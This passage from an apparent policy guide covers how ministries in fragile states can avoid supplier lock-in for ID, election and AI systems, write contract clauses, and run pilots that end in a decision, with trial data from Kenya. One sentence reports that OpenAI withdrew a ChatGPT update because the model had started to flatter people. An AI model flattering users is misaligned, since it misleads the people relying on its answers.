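Paying the old debt would have cost about 3 percent of the concession's value. That comparison exaggerates the cost of leaving the old supplier, because the concession would also have paid for nationwide enrolment and a civil registry. But a government that can't use its own register is in a weak position to bargain, and this one agreed to ten more years with a supplier it had not compared with any other. It also had no data protection law to govern what a foreign company does with citizens' fingerprints. Gebro and Wea report in *Liberia Turns to Austrian Firm to Rescue Troubled National ID System* that civil society groups had pointed out this gap.

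Techno Brain also had a reason to hold on to the database, if the registry's account is right. A firm that hands over everything before the last payment has little leverage over a government that is short of cash. A contract that protects only the ministry will deter careful suppliers or lead them to charge more.

### Kenya's election tablets

Kenya is a stronger state than Liberia, but its electoral commission also came to depend on a supplier, mainly for knowledge. Canada lent Kenya the money for voter registration kits for the 2013 election, and the French company Safran, later renamed Idemia, supplied them. Accounts differ on how Safran got the contract. According to AfriCommons, a personal blog, the government chose Safran as a substitute without competition. The Kenyan journalist Namu (2022) describes a hard-fought tender in which Safran's bid ranked second and the French embassy lobbied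 for months.

Before the 2017 election Kenya bought 45,000 tablets from the same company for €37 million, to identify voters and send in results. Foreign lending had helped to start the relationship, but Kenya made the larger purchase itself. *French multinational made 10s millions despite repeat failures* (Lighthouse Reports, 2022) cites leaked minutes of the electoral commission in which officials complained that the company had not passed on its knowledge, and one described the commission as "in a state of slavery to this company".

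Lighthouse reports that the tablets failed on election day. The Supreme Court annulled the presidential result and Kenya had to vote again within 60 days, far too little time to change supplier. According to Biometric Update's *IDEMIA defends value of biometric voter kits to Kenyan committee*, Idemia received a further contract worth about $25 million for the second vote, adding about 60 percent to the roughly $42 million for the first. Idemia maintains that every audit has confirmed it met its obligations.

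The commission brought in a rival, Smartmatic, for the 2022 election but could not afford to discard its existing equipment, so it added 14,100 Smartmatic kits to about 41,000 from Idemia. Biometric Update's *Kenyan elections poll day success belies suspicion of Smartmatic biometric voter kits* reports that the old kits had cost around 105,000 shillings each and the new ones around 227,000, though the new price may include software and support for the whole system. Keeping the old kits also kept the commission dependent on Idemia. Biometric Update's *Fears for a safe 2022 election in Kenya* quotes Idemia as saying that on 31 March 2022, ahead of the August vote, it gave the commission a free software development kit, which lets other programmers work with its products.

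The commission also had to move the voter register into the new supplier's database. An outside auditor then found 481,711 duplicate records and 246,465 dead voters, according to the Carter Center (2022), an American organisation that observes elections. Some or all of these errors may predate the move. A change of supplier is a good time to look for such errors, but it is better done with more than four months left before the election.

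The switch worked on election day, with about 200 failures among some 46,000 kits. Since then the commission has fallen out with Smartmatic too. The Standard's *Inside Smartmatic's, IEBC war over Sh500 million debt* reports that the company demanded at least $5.03 million in unpaid bills and asked a court to enforce an arbitrator's award. *IEBC sued over 'secret deal' with Smartmatic* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that a lawyer sued the commission in February 2026, alleging that it had quietly extended Smartmatic's contract to cover the 2027 election. The commission's chair had denied buying any technology for 2027.

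Smartmatic took its claim to an arbitrator, which is a better way for a supplier to pursue a debt than keeping a database closed, as Liberia's registry says its supplier did. A contract can require arbitration of payment disputes and forbid the supplier from withholding access to the database.

### What an AI supplier can hold

An AI tool can have the same problems, and it gives the supplier a few more things to keep when the contract ends. The most valuable local work is often in the prompt, the written instructions that the application sends to the model with every question. A ministry's clerks may spend months correcting its wording in Krio and collecting good sample answers. If the contract treats this work as the supplier's own configuration, the ministry has to start again with the next firm.

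Tuning an open-weight model on local examples produces a file that the ministry can copy and move. A tuned hosted model normally stays on the developer's computers, so a clause that gives the ministry ownership of it achieves little. In that case, the ministry can usefully own only the examples, which it could use to tune a different model.

Logs in the supplier's account are easy to lose in the same way, and the developer often keeps its own record for only a short time. The application should therefore write each log entry straight into storage that the ministry controls.

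AI companies also withdraw the models they host. In April 2025 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would withdraw a preview of GPT-4.5, and Anthropic's policy that year was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Sixty days is a short time for a government. The notice goes to whoever holds the account, usually an engineer at the supplier, who may take two weeks to pass it on. The tests take five days to mark in each language, and a poor result means rewriting the prompt and marking again. If a committee that meets once a month must approve the change, the deadline may pass before it does so.

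A developer can also change a model without withdrawing it. Developers often offer a model under both a dated name, which always refers to one version, and a general name, which refers to the latest. An application that uses the general name gets each new version automatically, without needing the ministry's approval. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT under its existing name, then withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people. ChatGPT users could complain to each other in English, but a fall in accuracy in a smaller language might go unnoticed for months.

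Regular testing can catch such changes if each test has enough questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 percent of 300 test questions right in March and 87 percent of a different 300 in June. That difference could easily be chance, but a fall to 84 percent probably isn't. Using the same questions both times makes smaller changes easier to spot, but the ministry has to keep those questions private, or the supplier may adjust the prompt to suit them.

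The main AI developers serve only the countries on their published lists, and the cloud companies that resell their models may have different lists. Some omissions are due to sanctions and others to company policy. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China and other unsupported places about two weeks' notice that it would block their traffic from 9 July. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions to firms more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries, wherever those firms operate.

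A fragile state is more likely to lose access under such a list, because a coup can bring new sanctions within weeks. The ministry may also be unable to buy a tool that an implementer in Washington or Nairobi demonstrated from its own account. Before signing, the ministry should open an account in its own name, from its own country, and pay a small bill with its own money. If it can't, the project will probably fail when the implementer leaves.

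### Three ways to run the model

A ministry can use a hosted model, pay a contractor to run an open-weight model, or have the government or a regional body run one.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model, run by a contractor | Open-weight model, run by the government or a regional body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Grows with use, with no machines to buy | A fee per use or per month | Mostly fixed, so it pays only when use is high and steady |
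| **Skills the ministry needs** | People to test answers and manage the contract | The same, and someone who can tell whether the contractor's work is sound | The same, and engineers on call day and night |
| **Performance** | Usually the strongest, though it may change | Usually somewhat weaker, but the version stays fixed and can be tuned further | The same model, with more interruptions if power or machines fail |
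| **Control** | The developer decides on retirement, price and countries | The ministry can move the model to another firm if it holds the files | The widest on paper, though it rests on a few staff and imported chips |

The ministry should first consider how models test in the local languages, because a model that gives wrong advice in one of them is a poor choice even if it is easy to move to another supplier. If only a hosted model passes, the ministry should use it and keep the best open-weight model as a reserve, with its test scores on file. If an open-weight model also passes, the contractor arrangement is usually best for a small ministry, because the contractor supplies the engineers and the ministry can replace the contractor.

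Nigeria's GovGuide looks like an example of the contractor arrangement. The communications ministry launched it on 21 May 2026 as a voice and text assistant that answers questions about government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Media Rights Agenda's *Communications Ministry, Meta Launch GovGuide Nigeria, an AI-Powered Government Services Chatbot* (2026) quotes Meta's head of public policy as saying that a Nigerian company, Publica AI, built it on Meta's open models, which include Llama. TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* reports that Meta built it with the ministry, a national AI centre and Publica AI.

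That disagreement matters when something breaks, because the ministry needs to know which firm has to fix it. GovGuide does have one advantage, since Meta can't switch off a Llama model that someone has already downloaded. But Llama comes under Meta's own licence, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, says the licence doesn't meet it.

The launch announcement doesn't say who hosts the service, or who owns the logs, the prompts, and the recordings and text from the hundreds of people who contributed in Nigerian languages. If Publica AI hosts the service and owns all of this material, the ministry could replace the model and still be unable to change supplier. Publishing the contract would show whether that is the case.

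Germany's experience is a better test of the claim that open source ends dependence. FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development ministry, supported open AI data, models and tools in Africa and Asia from 2019 to 2026. Its *Lessons Learned* reports that in several cases neither the programme nor its partner had a sound plan for operating and maintaining an AI system already in use. In one case, the company that built the system kept it running free of charge after its contract ended. This worked while people needed the system most, but it later shut down in a disorderly way.

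Some contracts also left out the handover of data, models and applications. Contractors were hard to reach once their contracts had ended, and FAIR Forward's own staff had to do much of the work. An open licence gave the staff the right to use the files but did not oblige the contractors to respond.

Open-source software still costs money to set up and run, as the World Bank warns borrowers, and Biometric Update's *Direction for open source DPI sustainability, local ownership established* reports that governments have not recognised these costs early enough. A country without its own data centres also has to rent chips from foreign cloud companies, so the ministry can choose its provider but still depends on one.

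Open source lowers the cost of switching suppliers where a second competent firm exists. A ministry can test for this by counting the organisations that could take over the system within a month and would want the job. If there is only one, the ministry is still locked in, whatever the licence. A donor may do more for the ministry's independence by training staff at a second local company than by spending the same money on a larger model.

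Requiring open source can also backfire. FAIR Forward found that a strict open-source condition reduced the number of start-ups that applied to one of its programmes, but that leaving the condition out can create local monopolies. German procurement law was an obstacle when it wanted to buy an open-source model for monitoring soil, because requiring open source can look like a restriction on the market. FAIR Forward made progress by tying the requirement to the project's needs, such as letting the partner country maintain the model without the original firm.

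FAIR Forward had its most encouraging result when it built a machine learning tool with a country's space agency, which had expertise that the responsible ministry lacked and could fit the tool into its existing systems. Many countries have no space agency, but a statistics office, a central bank or a university may have engineers when the ministry has none.

A regional body could do the same for several countries at once. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, and the company MeetKai announced a five-country pilot of locally governed AI in 2026, according to Developing Telecoms' *Collaboration aims to advance sovereign AI across Africa* (2026). The partners promise each country full control over its data and models, but there are no results yet. MeetKai also sells the platform the governments would build on. Sharing one platform lets the five governments bargain together, but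 a price increase would affect all of them at once.

### The clauses and what each one prevents

The table below uses plain language. A ministry's lawyer can turn each line into a contract clause, and officials should be able to explain every line to the supplier in a meeting.

| The contract requires that | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| Every month the supplier puts a full copy of the data and logs, with any keys needed to read them, in storage that the ministry controls, in a format that any firm can open | A supplier closing the database during a quarrel, or taking the records with it when it goes bankrupt |
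| The ministry, its auditors and any expert they appoint may inspect the system, its records and the subcontractors | A supplier choosing what outsiders see |
| The supplier runs only the model version that the contract names, and records that version with each answer | Silent updates |
| The supplier forwards any retirement notice within five days, and no new model answers the public until it passes the ministry's tests in every language | A rushed change that harms one group of users |
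| The ministry owns the prompts, sample answers, test questions and document index, and the files of any tuned model that can be moved | Paying twice for the same local work |
| The supplier delivers source code written for the project, and leaves the code of its own products with an independent agent | Being unable to repair the system if the firm closes |
| Once a year the supplier helps another firm to run the service for a trial | Discovering on the last day that something is missing |
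| The supplier states in its original bid what its help with a handover will cost | An exit fee that the supplier sets once the ministry has no choice |

The World Bank's guidance has sample wording for much of this. Its data clause gives the buyer ownership of everything the system generates, including system logs, and the right to a full copy, with passwords, at any time. Another clause requires that the system can export its data without the contractor's help. Auditors get access on ten working days' notice, or 48 hours for an urgent security matter, and the contractor must keep its records for five years after the final payment. For code that a firm won't hand over, the Bank recommends escrow, in which an independent agent keeps a copy and releases it if, for example, the firm goes bankrupt or stops providing support.

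The wording is a good start, but it suits older software better than AI. The sample clauses don't cover model versions, retirement notices, prompts or tuned models, so the ministry has to add them. Escrow doesn't help with a hosted model either, because the developer will not deposit it. The guidance also lists subscriptions to AI services among the things a borrower can buy by requesting quotations. That is sensible for a small purchase, but a buyer who picks the cheapest of three quotations usually signs the seller's standard terms, which rarely contain any of the clauses above.

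The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI fill part of the gap. Procurement experts drafted them with the European Commission's support, and the 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses cover record-keeping, human oversight, audits and rights over data sets. They leave payment, intellectual property and liability to the main contract, so on their own they would not have protected Liberia. Because they follow the structure of the EU's AI Act, a ministry in a country without such a law should write the duties out in full instead of copying references to the Act.

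The digital public goods standard applies to products, not contracts. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international initiative with UN backing, lists software and other tools that meet the standard's nine requirements, which include an open licence, clear ownership, good documentation and a way to extract data. The list is a reasonable place to start a shortlist. A listing means that other people are allowed to run the software, but the buyer still has to find out whether anyone nearby has the skills to do so.

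The trial switch is the most important of these clauses to insist on. A second firm, or the ministry's own IT officer, takes the latest monthly copy and tries to run the service with a different model on a different host. Based on the chatbot's budget, testing 300 questions in each of three languages would cost about $15 in model fees and $900 in marking, plus perhaps a week of an engineer's time. The team records how long the work took and anything that was missing, such as a password or an undocumented step. The supplier must then provide the missing items before its next payment. Companies run similar drills to prepare for fires and cyberattacks. There is little evidence from aid projects on how well trial switches work, but they are cheap enough to try without it.

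### How a weak buyer can enforce them

A ministry in a fragile state is unlikely to persuade OpenAI or Google to rewrite their terms, so it should separate the clauses it can negotiate from those it can only obtain by choosing the right product. The local supplier or contractor can agree to deliver logs, prompts and monthly copies, which it controls. The developer decides whether to offer fixed versions, how much notice to give and which countries to permit, so the ministry should read the developer's published terms and reject a product that doesn't meet its needs.

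A ministry can also use money to influence the supplier, especially before it signs the contract and while it still owes payments. The World Bank suggests giving the handover plan 10 to 15 percent of the technical marks when comparing bids. In its example payment schedule, an independent checker has to confirm results before the supplier is paid. The schedule ties 20 percent of payment to the system staying up and 10 percent to a security audit, but none to whether the buyer could change supplier. A ministry could hold back another 10 percent until a second firm has restored the service from the exported files.

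The supplier needs protection in return. A donor can put the final payments into a separate account at the start, and an independent checker can release them when the work is done. The contract can then bar the supplier from shutting down the system over an unpaid bill and require that an arbitrator settle such disputes. In Liberia, such an account would have needed $1.7 million, less than the World Bank money that the unpaid debt delayed.

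Courts are slow, and a foreign supplier may have no assets in the country. With a performance guarantee, the supplier's bank promises to pay the ministry a fixed sum if the supplier breaks the contract, so the ministry can collect that much without pursuing the firm abroad. A guarantee costs money, and a small local company may be unable to get one, so holding back a smaller sum from its payments may work better.

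The World Bank's strongest penalty is debarment, which excludes a firm from projects the Bank finances. The World Bank (2020) debarred Techno Brain's Kenyan company for 28 months over collusive and fraudulent practices in a Liberian public finance project, which was separate from the identity system. But debarment punishes misconduct such as fraud, so a supplier that is merely slow to hand over a database is unlikely to face it.

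A ministry with no lawyer who knows software can get outside help. UNDP, the UN's development agency, has supported more than 80 countries since 2008 in buying identity, election and other government systems, and the World Bank recommends that weaker buyers hire an independent technical adviser before they invite bids. Lighthouse points out that both agencies promoted biometric voting technology as a remedy for disputed elections, so neither is neutral. The adviser should have no stake in which product wins and should answer to the ministry.

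Publishing the contract costs even less. Kenya never made the cost of its 2017 election contract public, according to Namu, and officials raised their doubts in private minutes. In Liberia, the government had already signed the contract, but legislators read it and found the defects before it took effect. A donor can require the ministry to publish the contract, with prices, before signing, to give rival firms and journalists time to object.

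If the supplier will accept only one clause, it should be the one that gives the ministry a monthly copy of the data and logs. Every other clause depends on making the supplier act after relations have gone bad. By then the ministry already has the copy, and it can hire a new firm without help from a judge, a donor or the old supplier.

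## Running pilots that end in a decision

A pilot is a small, temporary version of a system, meant to show whether the full version is worth buying. Many aid-funded pilots end without anyone in the ministry deciding whether to accept or reject the system. The grant ends, the implementer writes a report, and the tool either stops or continues through somebody's goodwill.

### Why pilots pile up

Each donor tends to want its own project, with its own software. McCann (2012), in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, described a "gold-rush frenzy" to give a few village health workers branded phones and apps. He was working for UNICEF in Uganda, where one project might track drug shortages on Samsung phones and another on BlackBerries, with no way to combine their data. He thought large aid organisations should stop budgeting for their own software platforms.

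The people who run a pilot are usually paid from its grant. If they recommend closing it, they lose their jobs. If the ministry takes the tool over, it may have no post for them, or only one at a civil servant's wage. So a second pilot with another donor suits them better than either outcome.

The price the ministry sees is often too low. Huang, Blaschke and Lucas (2017) point out in *Beyond pilotitis* that implementers leave out donated equipment, discounts from phone companies and their own staff's unpaid help, all of which tend to disappear when the pilot grows.

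Pilots measure success by the number of users because that figure is available before the grant closes. Malawi's COVID-19 chatbot had many users, but hardly anyone used it to report symptoms. The International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, reports that its AI assistant for teachers in north-east Nigeria grew from about 400 users to 4,700, and expects more than 22,000 by the end of 2026. This is good evidence that teachers can use the tool in a war-affected region with poor connections, but it does not show whether their pupils read better.

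The organisation writes that tools are too often built, tested, written up and "quietly abandoned" because they can't fit into larger systems, and that it is still unclear whether its own will succeed. An early version of its information assistant met quality standards about 75 percent of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70 percent, but a person had to check every answer before it went out. A donor could call that pilot a success or a failure depending on which measure it had agreed to use, and few pilots begin with such an agreement.

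### Uganda's halt on new pilots

Uganda's health ministry issued an order to try to stop pilots from accumulating. According to *Scaling Up mHealth*, about 23 of the country's 36 mobile health projects in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot phase. The World Bank's *ICTs to transform health in Africa* shows a map with more than 50 eHealth pilots and predicts that most will remain "pilots for life" because nobody designed them to grow or to exchange data. The map became notorious in digital health, and *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* reprints it to illustrate disorder that was probably common in other countries too.

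According to Zere, in an article for the Ugandan health rights group CEHURD, Uganda's health ministry issued a directive in January 2012 halting new eHealth projects until it finished writing guidelines, except for projects that got its administrative approval. The ministry wanted new projects to exchange data with other systems, be sustainable, and follow its data requirements and the country's computer laws. Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues (2015), some of them ministry officials, explain in *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* that the aim was to get the most public benefit from government and donor money.

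One of the few projects the ministry approved was mTrac, which lets health workers text weekly reports on diseases and medicine stocks from their own phones. It began as a pilot in two districts in 2009 and 2010. By March 2013 it covered every government health facility in all 112 districts, and by June 2015 it covered about 4,400 facilities, including most private ones. It used the ministry's existing paper forms and sent data to the national health database, so districts didn't have to learn a new way of reporting.

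Huang and colleagues report that shortages of the main malaria medicine fell from 25 to 14 percent over 18 months after mTrac started. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to mTrac, and districts that ignored the data still ran out of medicines. Donors paid most of the start-up cost of about $4.5 million. The ministry took on some running costs, such as internet connections and software maintenance, but not the text messages. The designers paused a part of the system for village volunteers because the supply chain could not deliver the medicines the volunteers reported missing.

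mTrac is weaker evidence for the halt than it looks. Britain's aid department had proposed taking it nationwide in 2011, before the directive, and UNICEF, which supplied the underlying software, was involved from the start. UNICEF employed both McCann, who praised the halt, and Blaschke, one of the three who wrote up mTrac's success. A reader who commented on McCann's article warned that central vetting might reward personal connections. The same reader described a remote district in another East African country that had to give up a working system for an unfinished national one its staff didn't trust.

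The ministry was still working on the guidelines in January 2015, three years into the halt, when it held a workshop on "draft 0" of an eHealth framework. Each participant wrote one priority on a card. Of the 132 cards, 36 were about information services, 31 about technical standards and only two about financial management, although most pilots run out of money.

When the Uganda Ministry of Health wrote its *Uganda National eHealth Strategy* for 2017 to 2021, most eHealth projects were still stand-alone and donor-funded, and many lacked local ownership. The strategy's annex of pilots names six and leaves the other rows blank, so the ministry apparently had no full list of the pilots it was trying to control. The executive summary refers to "the Tanzanian health sector", which suggests that the text was adapted from a Tanzanian document.

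The government called for an end to pilots again in May 2023. ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) counts more than 50 over the previous decade, many of them redundant, and reports that partners were reluctant to connect their projects to national systems. These counts cover different years and use different definitions, so they can't show whether the number of pilots fell, but they suggest that the halt did not solve the problem. It restricted new projects, so existing ones could continue without a decision, and donors still had the same reasons to fund their own.

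### Sierra Leone's chatbot

Some AI pilots now have local demand, which many of Uganda's pilots lacked. EdTech Hub, an education technology programme supported by British aid, placed AI experts in the education ministries of six countries for about six months to build each ministry's first AI prototype. In Sierra Leone the expert was Mohamed Alpha, a Sierra Leonean engineer who trained at Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Rwanda and joined the project in October 2025.

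He worked with the minister's eight-person delivery team, which prepares reports for donors and partners. Its members had to go through department heads for basic figures, and often got them late or not at all. They asked for a WhatsApp chatbot that would give them figures such as the number of teachers or pupils, or examination results.

Alpha built the chatbot on an existing platform because building one from scratch would have cost more than $100,000. It searches documents by meaning as well as by keyword, and a GPT-4 model writes the answer from the passages it finds. The documents come from the ministry, the Teaching Service Commission and a partner organisation, and Alpha verified them first. Every answer cites its source. If two sources disagree, the chatbot gives no definite figure until someone has checked.

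Those are sensible safeguards, and the team uses the chatbot most days, according to its logs. That evidence comes from the man who built it, in an interview published by the programme that employed him. EdTech Hub also lists $100,000 of avoided cost, eight staff trained and approval from 17 district directors. None of this shows whether donor reports now go out sooner or contain fewer mistakes, which was the reason for building the chatbot.

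The chatbot runs on a one-year licence, and nobody has decided who will host it afterwards. Alpha also reads the logs and improves the tool when users rate an answer as poor. If he leaves and nobody replaces him, the data will probably go wrong first. Next year the chatbot will still give this year's number of teachers, citing a verified document, and a member of the team may copy it into a budget. The citation makes the old figure look more reliable than a colleague's guess. When two sources disagree, the chatbot will keep withholding an answer because nobody will have the job of finding out which is right.

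Alpha knows this, and says the tool needs an owner for the data inside the ministry, a website that someone updates (the ministry's had not changed in about four years) and a routine for adding new records. He would have spent less time on the chatbot and more on that groundwork. The ministry could find out how much it depends on Alpha by having one of the eight read the logs and add documents for a month while he only watches. Losing the chatbot would do limited harm, since the team can still ring the department heads.

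EdTech Hub's account gives less detail about the other five ministries. Each built a prototype with its own expert, and Alpha says that three of the six independently chose document search tools. He thinks this shows that ministries collect data and then lose track of it. They may also have chosen these tools because an engineer can build one in six months. When the prototype is finished, the ministry's next budget may still be a long way off.

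### Better records without healthier patients

Even a pilot with keen users and good measurements can end without answering its main question. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, which has tested the same kind of tool twice. The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes, the software sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

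Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. About half the clinicians had the AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that these clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than the others. The reduction in diagnostic errors was roughly one for every 18 visits. All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave.

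In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The doctors judged what clinicians had written down, and a prompt to record a missing temperature improves the record even if the treatment stays the same. Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, so both organisations had an interest in the result.

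In a later, stricter test, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without version 2.0. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

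Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the notes were again better with the tool, and the diagnoses and treatment plans were more appropriate.

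The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions in its headline, and a minister who reads only that would expect healthier patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and is also paying for Horizon 1000, so it had good reason to want a clear answer. It deserves credit for funding a trial that could disappoint it.

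Several things may explain why better notes did not lead to a measurable gain. About 98 percent of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated about 92 percent as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the reviewers considered their response unjustified in 716. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but a better model would mainly reduce the small share of unsafe or inappropriate warnings.

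The tool may also help in ways that don't show within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and credits AI Consult with the referral that confirmed a heart problem. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A baby like that could easily seem well two weeks later and count as a success in either group.

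Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm linked to the tool, but warned that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in hospital stays and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the partners decided not to extend the trial. The model cost four US cents a patient to run, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Those savings don't account for the cost of the record system, the engineers or the training.

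Penda's conditions are better than those in most fragile states. Its clinics are urban and private, have kept electronic records since 2017, and audit their clinicians regularly. Before AI Consult, simple rule-based reminders and other quality-improvement work had already raised adherence to national guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good where care starts out worse. That is possible, but the tool might not run in a clinic with paper notes and a few hours of power, and clinicians without a laboratory couldn't act on a recommendation to order a blood test.

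Few AI tools have this much evidence behind them. The review *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* found that the evidence on AI comes mainly from accuracy studies, while text message reminders have the strongest evidence of health benefits. The benefits of the newest tools are therefore the least certain.

### A protocol that forces a decision

A pilot protocol is a short document, agreed before launch, that sets out what the pilot will measure and what will happen depending on the results. Suppose the invented ministry of social affairs from the earlier example now has its rules in one dated document and wants to give clerks an AI assistant on a phone. A clerk would type a claimant's question and read out an answer drawn from the rules.

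| Part of the protocol | What the ministry commits to |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the assistant help people who qualify for a child allowance to get it? |
| **Comparison group** | Of 20 district offices, a public draw gives the assistant to 10; all 20 get the printed rules |
| **Outcome** | The claimant has her first payment within 60 days of her visit |
| **Minimum effect** | A rise from 40 to 55 percent |
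| **Stopping rule** | Pause if the assistant wrongly tells three or more people in 100 checked cases that they don't qualify |
| **Decision** | The director of benefits, by name, on 31 May 2027; without a decision, the assistant goes off that day |
| **Funded next step** | $60,000 for the first year in every office, set aside before the pilot starts |

The comparison offices get the printed rules because clear rules might account for most of the gain. Otherwise, the ministry could pay for an AI tool when printed rules would have been enough. Holding the draw in public protects the director from the charge that she favoured her home district.

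Interviewers at the door enrol people who seem to qualify, then phone or visit them 60 days later without knowing which offices have the assistant. Phone calls alone would miss claimants without phones, who are likely to be among the poorest. Asking claimants directly also avoids relying on the ministry's payment records, which may be part of the problem.

The clerks practise in January, before enrolment in February, because Korom and colleagues found that the effect of AI Consult grew after a settling-in period. The supplier keeps the same model version and instructions throughout so that the ministry knows what it tested. The last follow-up is at the end of April, which leaves a month to analyse the results.

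In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. A ministry could ask a university lecturer and a retired judge to play the same role. They should be able to stop the pilot for harm, but not for early signs of success. If officials check the results five times and announce success the first time the results look convincing, the chance of wrongly declaring success rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

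If the assistant is turned off by default when the pilot ends, whoever wants to keep it has to justify doing so. In most pilots, the tool instead stays on until the money ends. A useful tool might be turned off for a few weeks because the director is ill, so the protocol should name a deputy who can make the decision. Clerks can still use the printed rules while the assistant is off.

### How many people the pilot needs

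The minimum effect should depend on what else the ministry could buy with the same money. Suppose 20,000 eligible people visit the offices each year and the assistant costs $60,000 a year. If it gets 15 more people in every 100 paid on time, that is 3,000 people at $20 each. If extra clerks could do the same for about $20 a person, a gain of less than 15 in 100 would not justify the assistant.

The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people each group needs:

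n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, 0.40 and 0.55. The 7.84 comes from two common conventions, a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The result is 170 people in each group.

That would be enough if everyone came from a different office. People at the same office deal with the same clerks and share the same power cuts, so 40 of them provide less information than 40 people from 40 offices. To correct for this, the ministry multiplies the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per office and ρ measures how alike people at the same office are. With 40 people per office and an assumed ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.78, which raises the number needed in each group to 302. Allowing for one person in ten who can't be found brings it to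 336, or nine offices. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are few offices, so the ministry adds one more to each group. The pilot then has 20 offices and 800 people.

| Rise in the share paid on time | Cost per extra person paid | Offices needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 45 percent | $60 | 154 | 6,160 |
| 40 to 50 percent | $30 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 40 to 55 percent | $20 | 20 | 800 |
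| 40 to 60 percent | $15 | 12 | 480 |

Small effects take large trials to detect. The Kenyan trial's team needed 9,000 patients to detect the fall in treatment failure they had planned for, from 2 to 1 percent. Their best estimate was a drop of about five failures per 1,000. Confirming a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent would take about 36,000 patients, by the formula above and with the trial's own allowances for clustering and lost patients.

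The value of ρ is a guess until someone measures it. Agweyu and colleagues' assumptions imply a ρ of about 0.006 for patients of the same clinician. If offices in the ministry's country differ enough that ρ is 0.05, the pilot needs 30 offices instead of 20. A country with only 16 districts could randomize clerks instead of offices, as Penda's trial randomized clinicians, but clerks share what they learn, so the comparison would understate the benefit.

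The ministry also needs a pass mark, so the director agrees to expand if the measured gain is 10 points or more and to close the pilot if it is less. With 800 people, about 10 points is the smallest gain that chance alone would rarely produce. An assistant that truly adds 15 points would pass more than four times in five, and one that adds nothing would pass about one time in 40. A pass mark of 15 points would be too strict, because an assistant that truly adds 15 points would miss it about half the time. A measured gain of exactly 10 points would mean $30 a person, which gives the director a reason to ask the supplier for a lower price before expanding.

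Measuring all this would cost the ministry far less than running the assistant for a year, even after paying someone to organise the work and analyse the results. Ten days of interviewing in each office at $30 a day costs $6,000, and 800 calls or visits at $5 each cost $4,000.

### When a trial is too much

Some tools don't need a trial. Sierra Leone's chatbot serves eight people, too few to divide into groups, and its answers are easy to check. The ministry could take 50 questions from past donor reports, send 25 to the chatbot and 25 through department heads as usual, and compare how long the answers take and how many match the current source. If the chatbot takes minutes and the department heads take days, 25 questions each are enough to show the difference. The end of the licence is the natural deadline for a decision, and the minister could name the person who has to make it.

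Where fighting closes offices or donors insist on a national launch, the ministry can phase the tool in and choose by lottery which offices get it first. The offices still waiting serve as the comparison group, and every office eventually gets the tool if it works. However, a ministry that has promised the tool to every office will find it hard to stop the rollout halfway.

The donor has to remove the penalty for a negative result. If the implementer's final payment depends on expansion, its staff will find reasons to expand. The donor can instead pay for a complete, published result, positive or negative, and extend the local staff's contracts three months past the decision date. The staff can spend that time extending the assistant to the other offices or, if it failed, saving its logs and writing down why.

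## Oversight that local staff can carry out

When a ministry keeps a system after its pilot, someone has to check the system's work every week for as long as it runs. Donors have often written the rules for these checks and kept the power to enforce them. The payroll system that the United States built for the Afghan army had many controls, but hardly anyone used them.

### The payroll of the Afghan army

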